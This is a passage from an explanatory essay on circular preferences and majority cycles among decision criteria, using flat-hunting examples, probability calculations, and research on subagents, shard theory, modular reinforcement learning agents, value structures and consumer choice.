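Butler and Pogrebna describe a similar argument about investment, made by David Butler and the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy. Portfolio X pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, Y always pays $3 million, and Z pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. X is likely to outperform Y, Y to outperform Z, and Z to outperform X. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the rival portfolio should therefore make circular choices. A manager who relied on transitivity would choose X over Z and lose five times out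 of nine.

The statistician John Pratt rejected this kind of argument in 1972, in reply to Colin Blyth, who had devised the example of the runners. Pratt thought such cycles reveal a flaw in the aim of picking the likelier winner, not in requiring preferences to be consistent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth because they think people may pursue whatever aim they like. But they find the aim psychologically implausible in another of Blyth's examples, a choice between pies, because most people care about how good the pie tastes, not whether it beats the one they turned down.

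Flats are more like pies than races, because a tenant has to live in 50 square metres whichever flat they turned down, and gains nothing from having picked the flat that won most comparisons.

A better defence of counting flats' advantages is that it saves effort. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare simple rules of this kind to rounding in arithmetic, and suggest that the resulting cycles may reverse only the order of nearly equal options. People's real preferences could then be consistent even when their choices are not, although Bar-Hillel and Margalit admit they have no independent way to check. But counting can also misorder options that are far from equal. In the table of scores, it puts flat D above flat B, whose total is five points higher.

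Others defend circular preferences more broadly. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, argues that someone's grounds for preferring A to B may differ from their grounds for preferring B to C, so their preferences need not be transitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some cycles are rational because choice is essentially comparative.

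### Why rare cycles don't show that criteria agree

Someone who rarely makes circular choices may have criteria that largely agree, or may be adding scores or following one criterion that outweighs the rest. May's experiment shows that people can be consistent even when their criteria disagree. He chose partners on whom the three criteria disagreed as much as three rankings can, and 45 of the 62 students still made no circular choices.

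The other two explanations are hard to tell apart. The 21 students who ranked the partners by intelligence may have ignored looks and wealth, or they may have added up all three criteria and given intelligence a large weight. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many consistent patterns in choices between gambles like Tversky's fit simple rules that use only one criterion.

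Even someone who does count, using three unrelated criteria, gets a cycle in only one in 18 trios of options, and so has about a 32% chance of getting through 20 separate trios without a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people who realise they are going in circles become more willing to trade one criterion off against another, which can remove the cycle.

Mistakes can also produce cycles, which makes the evidence even harder to interpret. If a person with consistent preferences makes mistakes in a share e of choices, independently each time, they produce a cycle in e × (1 − e) of trios. When e is 6%, they cycle in 5.6% of trios, the same rate as someone who counts three unrelated criteria without making mistakes. Birnbaum estimated error rates for choices between Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, and most were above 10%.

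A more informative test would ask people to rank the options on each criterion separately, then to choose between the options in pairs more than once. When the criteria rank three options in rotation, people who count criteria equally should choose in a particular loop, people who add should not loop, and people who follow one dominant criterion should choose in that criterion's order. To distinguish adding from following a dominant criterion, the experimenter could change the size of a difference without changing any ranking, for example by making the largest flat much larger. That should eventually change the choices of people who add, but not of people who count or follow price alone.

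If a test showed that certain people decide by counting criteria, a low rate of cycles in their choices among ordinary options would be some evidence that their criteria agree, perhaps because one learning history formed them all. A low rate would be little evidence of agreement in anyone else.

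## Could one learning history make a person's criteria agree?

A person's criteria form in one brain, from one set of experiences and rewards, so they might agree more than strangers' rankings do. Some ways of learning would have that effect, but others would make the criteria specialise or even produce a majority cycle. Nobody appears to have compared the rank correlation between one person's criteria with the correlation between different people's rankings.

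### What to compare with what

Taken literally, the hypothesis is that the average tau between one person's criteria is higher than the average tau between different people's rankings of the same options. This can be false for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose two strangers give the same flats the same scores on price, size and location, and add them with equal weights. They rank the flats identically, so the tau between their rankings is +1, even if the average tau between the three criteria is −1/3. Each stranger's overall ranking combines the criteria, which hides the disagreement between those criteria.

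Comparing single criteria is fairer. Suppose Anna and Ben each rank the same flats by comfort and by safety. If comfortable flats tend to be safer, Anna's comfort ranking will resemble both her own safety ranking and Ben's. Any extra agreement between Anna's own two rankings needs another explanation, and her learning history is one possibility.

A shared learning history cannot make one person's criteria agree more with each other than with another person's if the criteria are purely factual. Everyone who prefers lower rent and more space ranks the flats the same way on each criterion, so Anna's rent ranking agrees with her own size ranking exactly as much as with Ben's. In the data on cities, the average tau between different indicators was about −0.02, and no learning history could change that. The hypothesis therefore only matters for criteria that involve judgement, such as comfort or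 how safe a street feels.

### One reward and several criteria

Learning would make a person's criteria tend to agree if it turned each one into a rough forecast of the same thing, such as how happy the person would be in a flat. Suppose each criterion's score is the flat's true worth to the person plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Any two criteria's scores then have a correlation of 1/2, which corresponds to an expected tau of (2/π) × arcsin(1/2) = 1/3. In the perturbed culture, a tau of 1/3 gives three criteria about a 2% chance of a cycle among three options, compared with 5.6% for unrelated criteria.

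Whether a single reward signal makes the criteria agree depends on how they learn from it. If each learns separately to predict the whole reward, their predictions will tend towards the same value. But if they learn jointly, from the gap between the reward and their combined prediction, a criterion learns little from a reward that the others already predict.

Some animal experiments fit joint learning. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise signalled an electric shock, and then played the noise together with a light before further shocks. When he later presented the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning accounts for this with a simple rule:

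change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − combined prediction from all cues present)

The noise already predicted the shock, so the term in brackets was close to zero and the light gained almost no strength.

If a person's criteria learn like this, a new criterion mostly learns what the existing ones don't predict. In the extreme case, it learns exactly what one earlier criterion left unexplained. The two criteria's scores are then uncorrelated over the experiences that trained them, because anything that rose and fell with the earlier criterion's scores could already have been predicted from them.

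A more general reason to expect criteria to differ is that a criterion that repeats another adds nothing. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, one accounts for 81% of the variation in the other and leaves 19% unexplained. At a correlation of 0.5, 75% is unexplained. The criteria a person keeps may therefore be the ones that track different things.

This is a good argument against near-copies but a weak one against moderate agreement. Criteria that partly agree can be worth keeping because their errors partly cancel. In the model of worth plus error, a single criterion correlates at 0.71 with the flat's true worth, and the average of three correlates at 0.87.

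### A shared sense of which options are alike

A brain may also represent the options in the same way for every criterion. Someone who sees two city flats as similar and a country cottage as quite different may keep that grouping when judging comfort, safety and suitability for guests. This gives the criteria a shared structure but doesn't make them tend towards the same ranking, because the cottage can come first on one criterion and last on another.

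The structure still prevents some cycles. If every criterion follows this grouping, none ranks the cottage between the two flats, so the three homes cannot form a cycle. A cycle is still possible among three homes that all differ from one another to about the same degree.

However, a person's criteria may not share a single map of which options are alike. Two flats can be alike in comfort but not in safety. In Richards's simulations, voters who shared a map nearly always had a Condorcet winner, but letting just one camp redraw its own links disturbed the outcome about as much as letting every camp change one link.

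### What happens when criteria clash

A person whose criteria often conflict has a reason to revise them. Changing one criterion to rank options more like the others would create a common lean. But the person could also give one criterion more weight, or use each criterion only in certain situations. Either change could reduce conflict without making the criteria agree more.

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) gives changes in weight a central role. Sotala models the mind as a collection of subagents, semi-independent parts with different goals and no simple hierarchy. He asks how such a mind can behave consistently, given that many ways of combining preferences produce inconsistent behavior. His answer draws on a theory of the basal ganglia, brain structures involved in selecting actions. Different brain systems submit "bids" for or against an action, and strong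 bids suppress weaker ones until one action wins.

His example of a habit shows how reward can change a decision without producing agreement. Someone who looks at their phone whenever they are bored tries to let their mind wander instead. At first the new habit needs support from a subagent that plans ahead. If mind-wandering is more pleasant, reinforcement gives the new habit's bids more weight until they win without that support. The old habit loses influence but still favours looking at the phone.

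Other subagents, which Sotala calls protectors, form after bad experiences and can overrule the planning subagent to prevent a repeat. His example is Eric, who learns as a child that it is unsafe to refuse requests and develops a protector that makes him say yes. As an adult he takes on too much, so he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third produces exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

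Each new protector in this story forms because an earlier one caused harm, so a single history produces parts that oppose one another. It could even produce a cycle. Sotala does not assign rankings to Eric's subagents, but these would fit the story:

| | Planning | Saying yes | Avoiding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Go out and refuse requests | Go out and agree to requests | Stay at home |
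| Middle | Go out and agree to requests | Stay at home | Go out and refuse requests |
| Worst | Stay at home | Go out and refuse requests | Go out and agree to requests |

If each subagent has one vote, going out and agreeing beats staying at home, staying at home beats going out and refusing, and going out and refusing beats going out and agreeing. Eric's behaviour needn't be circular in Sotala's model, because the subagents don't have equal votes. If the first protector overrules the rest, Eric follows its ranking.

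Sotala describes a process that could bring subagents closer. People can re-examine the memories behind a protector, and if the old danger has passed, the protector can take a less extreme role. But he also gives reasons why disagreement can last. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, whereas the evidence that it does harm may come only from reading. Subagents in the same brain can therefore rely on different evidence. Sotala defines akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, as disagreement between subagents.

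He explains consistent behaviour mainly through unequal weights and vetoes, and his account doesn't imply that subagents agree. It combines ideas from neuroscience and psychotherapy, and he did not test it with new data.

### Different contexts, different rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory makes context even more important. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes human values as influences on decisions that rewarding events create and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, if a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this builds a "friendship shard".

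Shards that formed from the same events could easily favour the same options. Someone who is usually rewarded with good company and good food at the same dinners may learn to like those dinners for both reasons. But the theory gives no reason to expect agreement between shards that formed in different contexts, even though one reward system trained them all.

It also allows circular choices without any vote. The choice between flats A and B could depend mainly on concerns about money, B and C on space, and C and A on travel. In the original example, A is cheaper than B, B is larger than C, and C is closer than A, so the person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because only one criterion is active at a time, agreement between the criteria would be a poor guide to how often this happens.

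ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, argues that shard theory fits learning such as conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. If a broad goal or a person's self-image shapes many values at once, those values could share a bias that reinforcing each one separately would not produce.

A simulated learner in *A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum* shows how completely a change of context can reverse a ranking. The learner had to reach a goal in a grid, and the goal moved between two opposite corners every 150 episodes. It could learn both versions of the task in each of 50 sessions of 900 episodes. It formed a separate map of each location's value for each context, with the highest values near that context's goal, and switched maps when the goal moved.

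On a square grid where every move is along a row or column, the steps from any location to one corner and to the opposite corner add up to the same total. If the goal is in one of these corners in the first context and in the other corner in the second, ranking locations by closeness to the goal would therefore give exactly opposite orders, even though the same learner produced both rankings.

Criteria learned in three different contexts can produce a cycle, though two opposite rankings alone can't. Suppose someone learned to care about rent as a student, about space after having children and about travel after taking a job across the city. If they now give each criterion one vote, they have circular preferences over flats A, B and C, even though all three criteria are sensible and were learned within a single history.

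### Modules that learn from separate rewards

The clearest experiments on learners with several separately rewarded parts use simulated agents. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put an agent in a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent had four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, which steadily fell unless it found the matching resource. It had to keep each level close to a target of 5.

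The study compared two designs with about the same number of adjustable parameters. One was a single neural network trained on one reward that combined all four needs. The other used four networks, or modules, each rewarded only for its own need. The modules differed only in their rewards, since they shared one body and one sequence of experiences, and all received the same information about their surroundings and every internal level.

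Each module estimated the value of every possible move. Instead of having the modules vote, the agent added up their estimates and normally chose the move with the highest total. For a given state of the agent, these totals put the moves in a single order, with no cycles.

The size of a need also mattered. A module's reward was the reduction in the squared distance from its target, so gaining one unit gave a reward of 4.5² − 3.5² = 8 when the level was 4.5 below target, but only 1 when it was 1 below. Adding up the modules' estimates therefore lets an urgent need outweigh several minor ones, which counting the modules on each side would not.

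The modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents, even with almost no random exploration. Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, far above any level in the agents' earlier training. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

They suggest that disagreement between modules helps the agent explore. When one module's estimates win, the agent visits places the other modules would not have chosen, and those modules learn from the visit. If this is right, criteria can be useful partly because they disagree.

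The follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested such agents in a wider range of environments. They performed well when conditions changed and as the number of conflicting needs grew. The study suggests that these advantages might explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) also describes a modular design, in which each part learns a distinct policy from its own component of the reward.

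The 2022 paper does not report how far the modules' preferences agreed. There was little reason to expect agreement, because a trip to one corner of the environment did almost nothing for the other three needs. If all four resources had been in the same corner, separately rewarded modules should have learned to value the same places. Agreement among these modules therefore depends on which rewards occur together in their environment, not only on their shared body and history.

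The same could be true of people. Someone who grew up where the quiet streets were also the safe and friendly ones might develop criteria that agree, while someone from a city where the lively streets were the safe ones might not.

### Values arranged in a circle

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz did the best-known research on how human values relate to one another. In a study he published in 1992, people in 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz grouped the values into ten types and found that the types formed roughly a circle. Neighbouring types, such as power and achievement, tend to matter to the same people, while types on opposite sides, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend not to.

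These correlations show which values the same people consider important, but not whether those values rank options alike. Someone may care strongly about both power and achievement and still find that the most powerful of three jobs offers the least sense of achievement. The circle also looks broadly similar in many countries, so one person's particular history can't have produced it.

Schwartz argues, though, that the circle arises because actions that serve one value often help its neighbours and conflict with its opposites. Suppose we take this literally and treat each value as a direction on a flat map of options, with options ranking higher on that value the further they lie in its direction. Whether cycles are possible then depends on how widely a person's values spread around the circle.

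If an odd number of values all lie within less than half the circle, they can't produce a cycle. For any two options, a line through the centre separates the directions that favour one from those that favour the other. That line crosses the arc containing the values at most once, so the preference switches at most once along the arc, which makes the rankings single-crossing.

Three values that don't fit in a half circle can produce a cycle. If options A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the circle, and the three values are at 10, 130 and 250 degrees, the first value ranks the options ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB.

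Three directions chosen at random fit in a half circle 75% of the time, and five only 31%. In Schwartz's arrangement, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism are neighbours, so on this simplified map they would never produce a cycle. Stimulation, power and benevolence are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so they would produce cycles for some sets of options. A shared circular structure does not by itself prevent cycles, as with meeting times around a clock.

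### The closest measurements

Research on the halo effect comes nearest to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of someone to influence judgements of their separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of different qualities in the same men were too closely related. Among three of the raters, the average correlation between ratings of physique and intelligence was 0.31.

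In 2005 Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Frank Schmidt and Deniz Ones combined many studies of job performance to estimate how much of the correlation between qualities came from having the same person rate them all. They estimated that this effect, called halo, inflated the correlations by 33% when supervisors did the rating and 63% when colleagues did. So one person's judgements on different criteria seem to agree more than the facts warrant.

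This supports a common lean within one mind, but it doesn't show that a learning history caused it. A general impression formed on the spot could give the same lean to criteria that the rater learned separately. These studies also used correlations between ratings, not rankings, and people may rate employees differently from how they compare homes.

Even a sizeable halo might prevent few cycles. Suppose it raised the correlation between three criteria from 0.30 to 0.40. If the scores follow normal distributions, the expected tau would rise from 0.19 to 0.26. In the perturbed culture, that would lower the chance of a cycle among three options from about 3.3% to 2.7%.

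## Do hard choices undo the agreement between criteria?

Hard choices largely undo the agreement between criteria when there are three criteria. A person's criteria may agree across all the flats in a city but conflict over the few that need thought. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the example of a committee that admits graduate students. Test scores and grades tend to go together among applicants, but the committee doesn't need to deliberate over applicants who are strong on both or weak on both. The difficult cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse, and among them the two criteria disagree.

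### Why easy choices never cycle

One option dominates another if it beats it on every criterion. Three options can form a majority cycle only if none of them dominates another. Suppose A dominates B. Every criterion that ranks B above C also ranks A above C, so if B beats C on most criteria, A does too. This rules out the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reverse cycle is also impossible, because it requires B to beat A and no criterion ranks B above A.

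A longer cycle can include a dominated option, as it did among the four flats scored earlier. But if there are no ties, any set of options with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, in which no option dominates another.

The argument needs complete agreement on a pair. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* notes that with three voters, any majority larger than two thirds is unanimous and rules out a cycle. With more voters, a cycle can occur despite near-unanimity on a pair, as in the earlier example with 101 voters, where B beat C by 100 to 1.

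Covering, a weaker relation than dominance, also keeps two options out of the same three-way cycle. One option covers another if it beats that option by a majority and also beats everything that option beats. An option can be covered even when nothing dominates it. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) uses covering in its study of votes on who should receive which item.

### Counting the hard choices

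A choice among three options is hard if none of them is dominated. To count the hard choices for three criteria, we can fix the first criterion's ranking as ABC, which leaves 36 combinations of rankings for the other two. The choice is hard if at least one of these two ranks B over A, at least one ranks C over B, and at least one ranks C over A.

- CBA reverses all three pairs, so any combination that includes it is hard. There are 11 of these.
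- BCA reverses every pair except B and C, so it needs CAB or ACB as its partner. Each partner can come before or after it, which adds four combinations.
- CAB reverses every pair except A and B. Apart from BCA, already counted, it can only be combined with BAC, which adds two.

That makes 17 hard combinations out of 36. The first criterion can have any of six rankings, so 102 of the 216 profiles are hard, including all 12 cyclic ones. If the criteria are unrelated, the chance of a cycle is therefore 12 in 216 (5.6%) overall and 12 in 102 (11.8%) among hard choices.

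In the perturbed culture, each criterion adopts a shared ranking with probability θ and is otherwise random. If no more than one criterion adopts it, the choice is hard 17 times out of 36, as before. If two adopt it, the choice is hard only if the third criterion happens to hold the exact reverse, which has a probability of one in six and never produces a cycle. If all three adopt it, the choice is never hard. Adding these cases together gives

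P(hard) = 17/36 × (1 − θ)²(1 + 2θ) + θ²(1 − θ) ÷ 2

Dividing the overall chance of a cycle by this figure gives the chance among hard choices:

| θ | Share of choices that are hard | Cycles, all choices | Cycles, hard choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.8 makes cycles almost ten times rarer overall. Most of that drop occurs because hard choices become about four times rarer. Among the remaining hard choices, cycles become only 2.3 times rarer. This smaller drop occurs because, at a θ of 0.8, more than half of the hard choices have two criteria with the shared ranking and a third that reverses it, which cannot produce a cycle.

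Measured by rank correlation, the agreement between criteria disappears completely in hard choices. In a hard choice with three criteria, the criteria split two to one on every pair of options, so their average tau is −1/3, the lowest possible. At a θ of 0.8, the expected tau is +0.64 over all choices but −1/3 over hard choices, the same as in hard choices with unrelated criteria.

This also holds for longer shortlists. If three criteria are unrelated, someone who removes every dominated flat from a list of 100 is left with about 14 on average. Whichever flats remain, the average tau between the criteria over them is −1/3. A person whose single learning history had brought their criteria into close agreement would also get −1/3, though probably with fewer flats left.

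Hard choices allow more agreement when there are more criteria. With five, up to four can agree on each pair of options in a hard choice, so the average tau can be as high as +0.2. Five unrelated criteria produce a cycle in 6.9% of all choices and 8.3% of hard ones. At a θ of 0.8, these figures fall to 0.3% and 1.6%. Cycles are then about five times more common among hard choices than overall, but agreement has also made them about five times rarer among hard choices than with unrelated criteria.

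### Options that are about equally good

Removing dominated options is a mild form of screening. A shortlist may also leave out options that are clearly worse overall, even if they are best on one criterion. In the extreme case, all the remaining options have the same total score.

Suppose the scores on k criteria vary equally, and every two criteria have the same correlation, r. If the total is the same for every option, a criterion's score cannot vary with the total. Its variance and its covariances with the other k − 1 criteria must therefore add up to zero, which means that

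1 + (k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1)

For three criteria, the correlation after the screening is −1/2, whether it was 0 or 0.9 before. McClelland gives the same value as the limit for three equally correlated attributes. The limit is −1 for two attributes and −0.14 for eight.

If the scores also follow a normal distribution, deciding by a majority of three criteria produces a cycle among three such options about 22% of the time, nearly twice the rate for hard choices between unrelated criteria. Because the options all have the same total score, they lie on a plane, and the three criteria point in directions 120 degrees apart on it. This is the same arrangement that allowed widely spread values on a circle to produce cycles.

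A cycle among these options does little harm, though. Someone who cares about the total has no reason to prefer one to another, so they lose only time by cycling through them. Cycles that come from counting may therefore be most common where the choice matters least, which fits Bar-Hillel and Margalit's suggestion that simple rules mostly misorder options that are nearly equal.

### Do the options on offer conflict?

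The attributes of available products are likely to conflict for two reasons. Improving one attribute often requires giving up some of another, and competition removes products that are worse in every way. *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict* therefore treats conflict between attributes as typical of consumer choice.

In examples McClelland collected, the correlation between quality and low cost was −0.87 among eight undominated cars, and the correlation between police ammunition's power to stop someone and its low risk of killing them was −0.98. A Massachusetts school board considered six budgets that divided a fixed sum among four subjects. The correlations between the subjects ranged from −0.96 to +0.73, with an average of −0.33.

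These examples illustrate an argument and are not a sample of everyday choices. The criteria for the school budgets had to conflict, because money spent on one subject was unavailable for the others, and the correlation of −1/3 is what the formula above gives for four criteria with a fixed total. With only two criteria, as for the cars, the undominated options must be in exactly opposite orders on the two, so a strong negative correlation is also expected.

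Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, simulated choices among 21 options with six attributes. When the attributes correlated at +0.5 with one another, only 35% of the options (about seven) were undominated. When they correlated at −0.11, 95% (about twenty) were undominated. The simulation was then repeated with the correlations found among digital cameras that a shopping website recommended in December 2002. These correlations averaged zero, but some were strongly positive and others strongly negative, and the share of undominated options was close to the share at −0.11.

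The cameras are weaker evidence than they seem. With six completely unrelated attributes, one would expect about 82% of 21 options to be undominated. When there are many criteria, an option can easily be best at something, so most options remain undominated even if the criteria don't conflict. Removing the dominated options does not always make the correlations negative, although Fasolo and colleagues describe this as inevitable. If four of five criteria rank the options identically and the fifth reverses them, no option is dominated and the average correlation is positive.

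Green, Helsen and Shandler (1988), in *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations*, make a similar objection. They call the absence of dominated options "a rather weak property", because large sets with nine or ten attributes can often have no dominated options and still have no correlation between attributes. The calculations for three criteria therefore apply much less to someone who weighs ten criteria than to someone who attends to a few.

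In their own experiment, they asked 120 students to rate 32 imaginary flats on how likely they would be to consider renting each one. The descriptions gave the rent and six other features, such as noise, safety and the walk to classes. For a third of the students, the rent was unrelated to the other features. For the rest, better features raised the rent, as they would in a market.

A weighted sum of the features accounted for 71% of the variation in a student's ratings when rent was unrelated to quality, but only about 45% when rent rose with quality. The typical prediction error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Students in the second group used a narrower range of ratings, so errors of a similar size made up a larger share of the variation. This suggests that the flats had become closer in value, not that the students judged them more carelessly.

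Choices among conflicting options may also be hard to predict from easier choices. Green and colleagues say that Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose showed this by simulation in a 1986 working paper, published in 1989. A weighted sum fitted to options with unrelated attributes predicted choices among undominated options poorly. The experiment with flats did not confirm this. All the students ranked four new sets of four flats with market-like rents, and the fitted models correctly predicted the favourite in fewer than half of the sets, whichever kind of flat the student had rated before.

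Markets also fail to remove some bad options. Fasolo and colleagues cite research from 1988 that compared prices with quality ratings in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. In some product categories, the more expensive products were worse, so low price and high quality went together. Market prices also reflect only what buyers in general value. A tenant who works at night may find a flat that is cheap because it is dark in the mornings, and that is better than the alternatives on everything the tenant cares about.

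### Would anyone notice the cycle?

Even if a person's criteria conflict enough to produce a cycle, the person may use a decision rule that doesn't allow one. Adding up scores never allows a cycle, and counting criteria with unequal weights often doesn't. Fasolo and colleagues report that people choosing housing tend to give a few attributes high weights and the rest low ones. Their simulations used a standard formula that turns an order of importance into weights. For three criteria, the weights are 61%, 28% and 11%, so the first criterion outvotes the other two combined and cycles are impossible. For six, the first gets only 41%, and cycles remain possible.

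The same simulations suggest that following one criterion can be sensible even when attributes conflict. With unequal weights, choosing by the most important attribute alone lost less than a tenth of the difference in value between the best and worst options. With equal weights and conflicting attributes, a chooser had to use five of the six attributes to do as well.

People may also change how they decide when a choice becomes hard. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicted that the more negative the correlations between attributes, the more people would use strategies that take in most of the information and make trade-offs. If so, people would be least likely to count criteria in the choices where counting is most likely to produce a cycle. Easy choices reveal little about which people count criteria, because different rules tend to give the same answer. *Regions of rationality*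 (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) found that sensible simple rules mostly picked similar options when attributes were moderately to highly correlated, but that the choice of rule could matter when the correlations were low.

Indifference can also break a cycle. The three flats in the original example, A, B and C, rented for €900, €1,000 and €1,100. Suppose the tenant ignores a difference of €100 but not one of €200. Then B ties with both A and C, because B is larger but they are closer. C still beats A because it is larger and closer. The cycle is gone, although ignoring small differences can also create cycles, as it did for the employer comparing job applicants.

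Outside an experiment, people rarely compare every pair. Someone looking for a flat might keep the best one so far and compare it with each new one. With ten flats, that takes nine of the 45 possible comparisons. Each comparison includes a new flat, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. To discover a cycle, the person would have to go back to a flat they had rejected, and by then someone else may have rented it. If they did go back and preferred it this time, they might think they had changed their mind.

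A hidden cycle would still affect the outcome. When three flats form a cycle, a person who searches this way always ends up with the one they see last, whereas someone with consistent preferences picks the same flat whatever the order. Researchers could look for cycles by showing people the same options in different orders, but they would have to separate the effect of a cycle from a tendency to favour the option freshest in memory.

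Mistakes may also cause more cycles in hard choices, because people probably make more of them when options are closer in value. Someone with a consistent ranking who makes mistakes in 20% of comparisons produces a cycle in 16% of trios, which is more often than deciding by a majority of three unrelated criteria does in hard choices.
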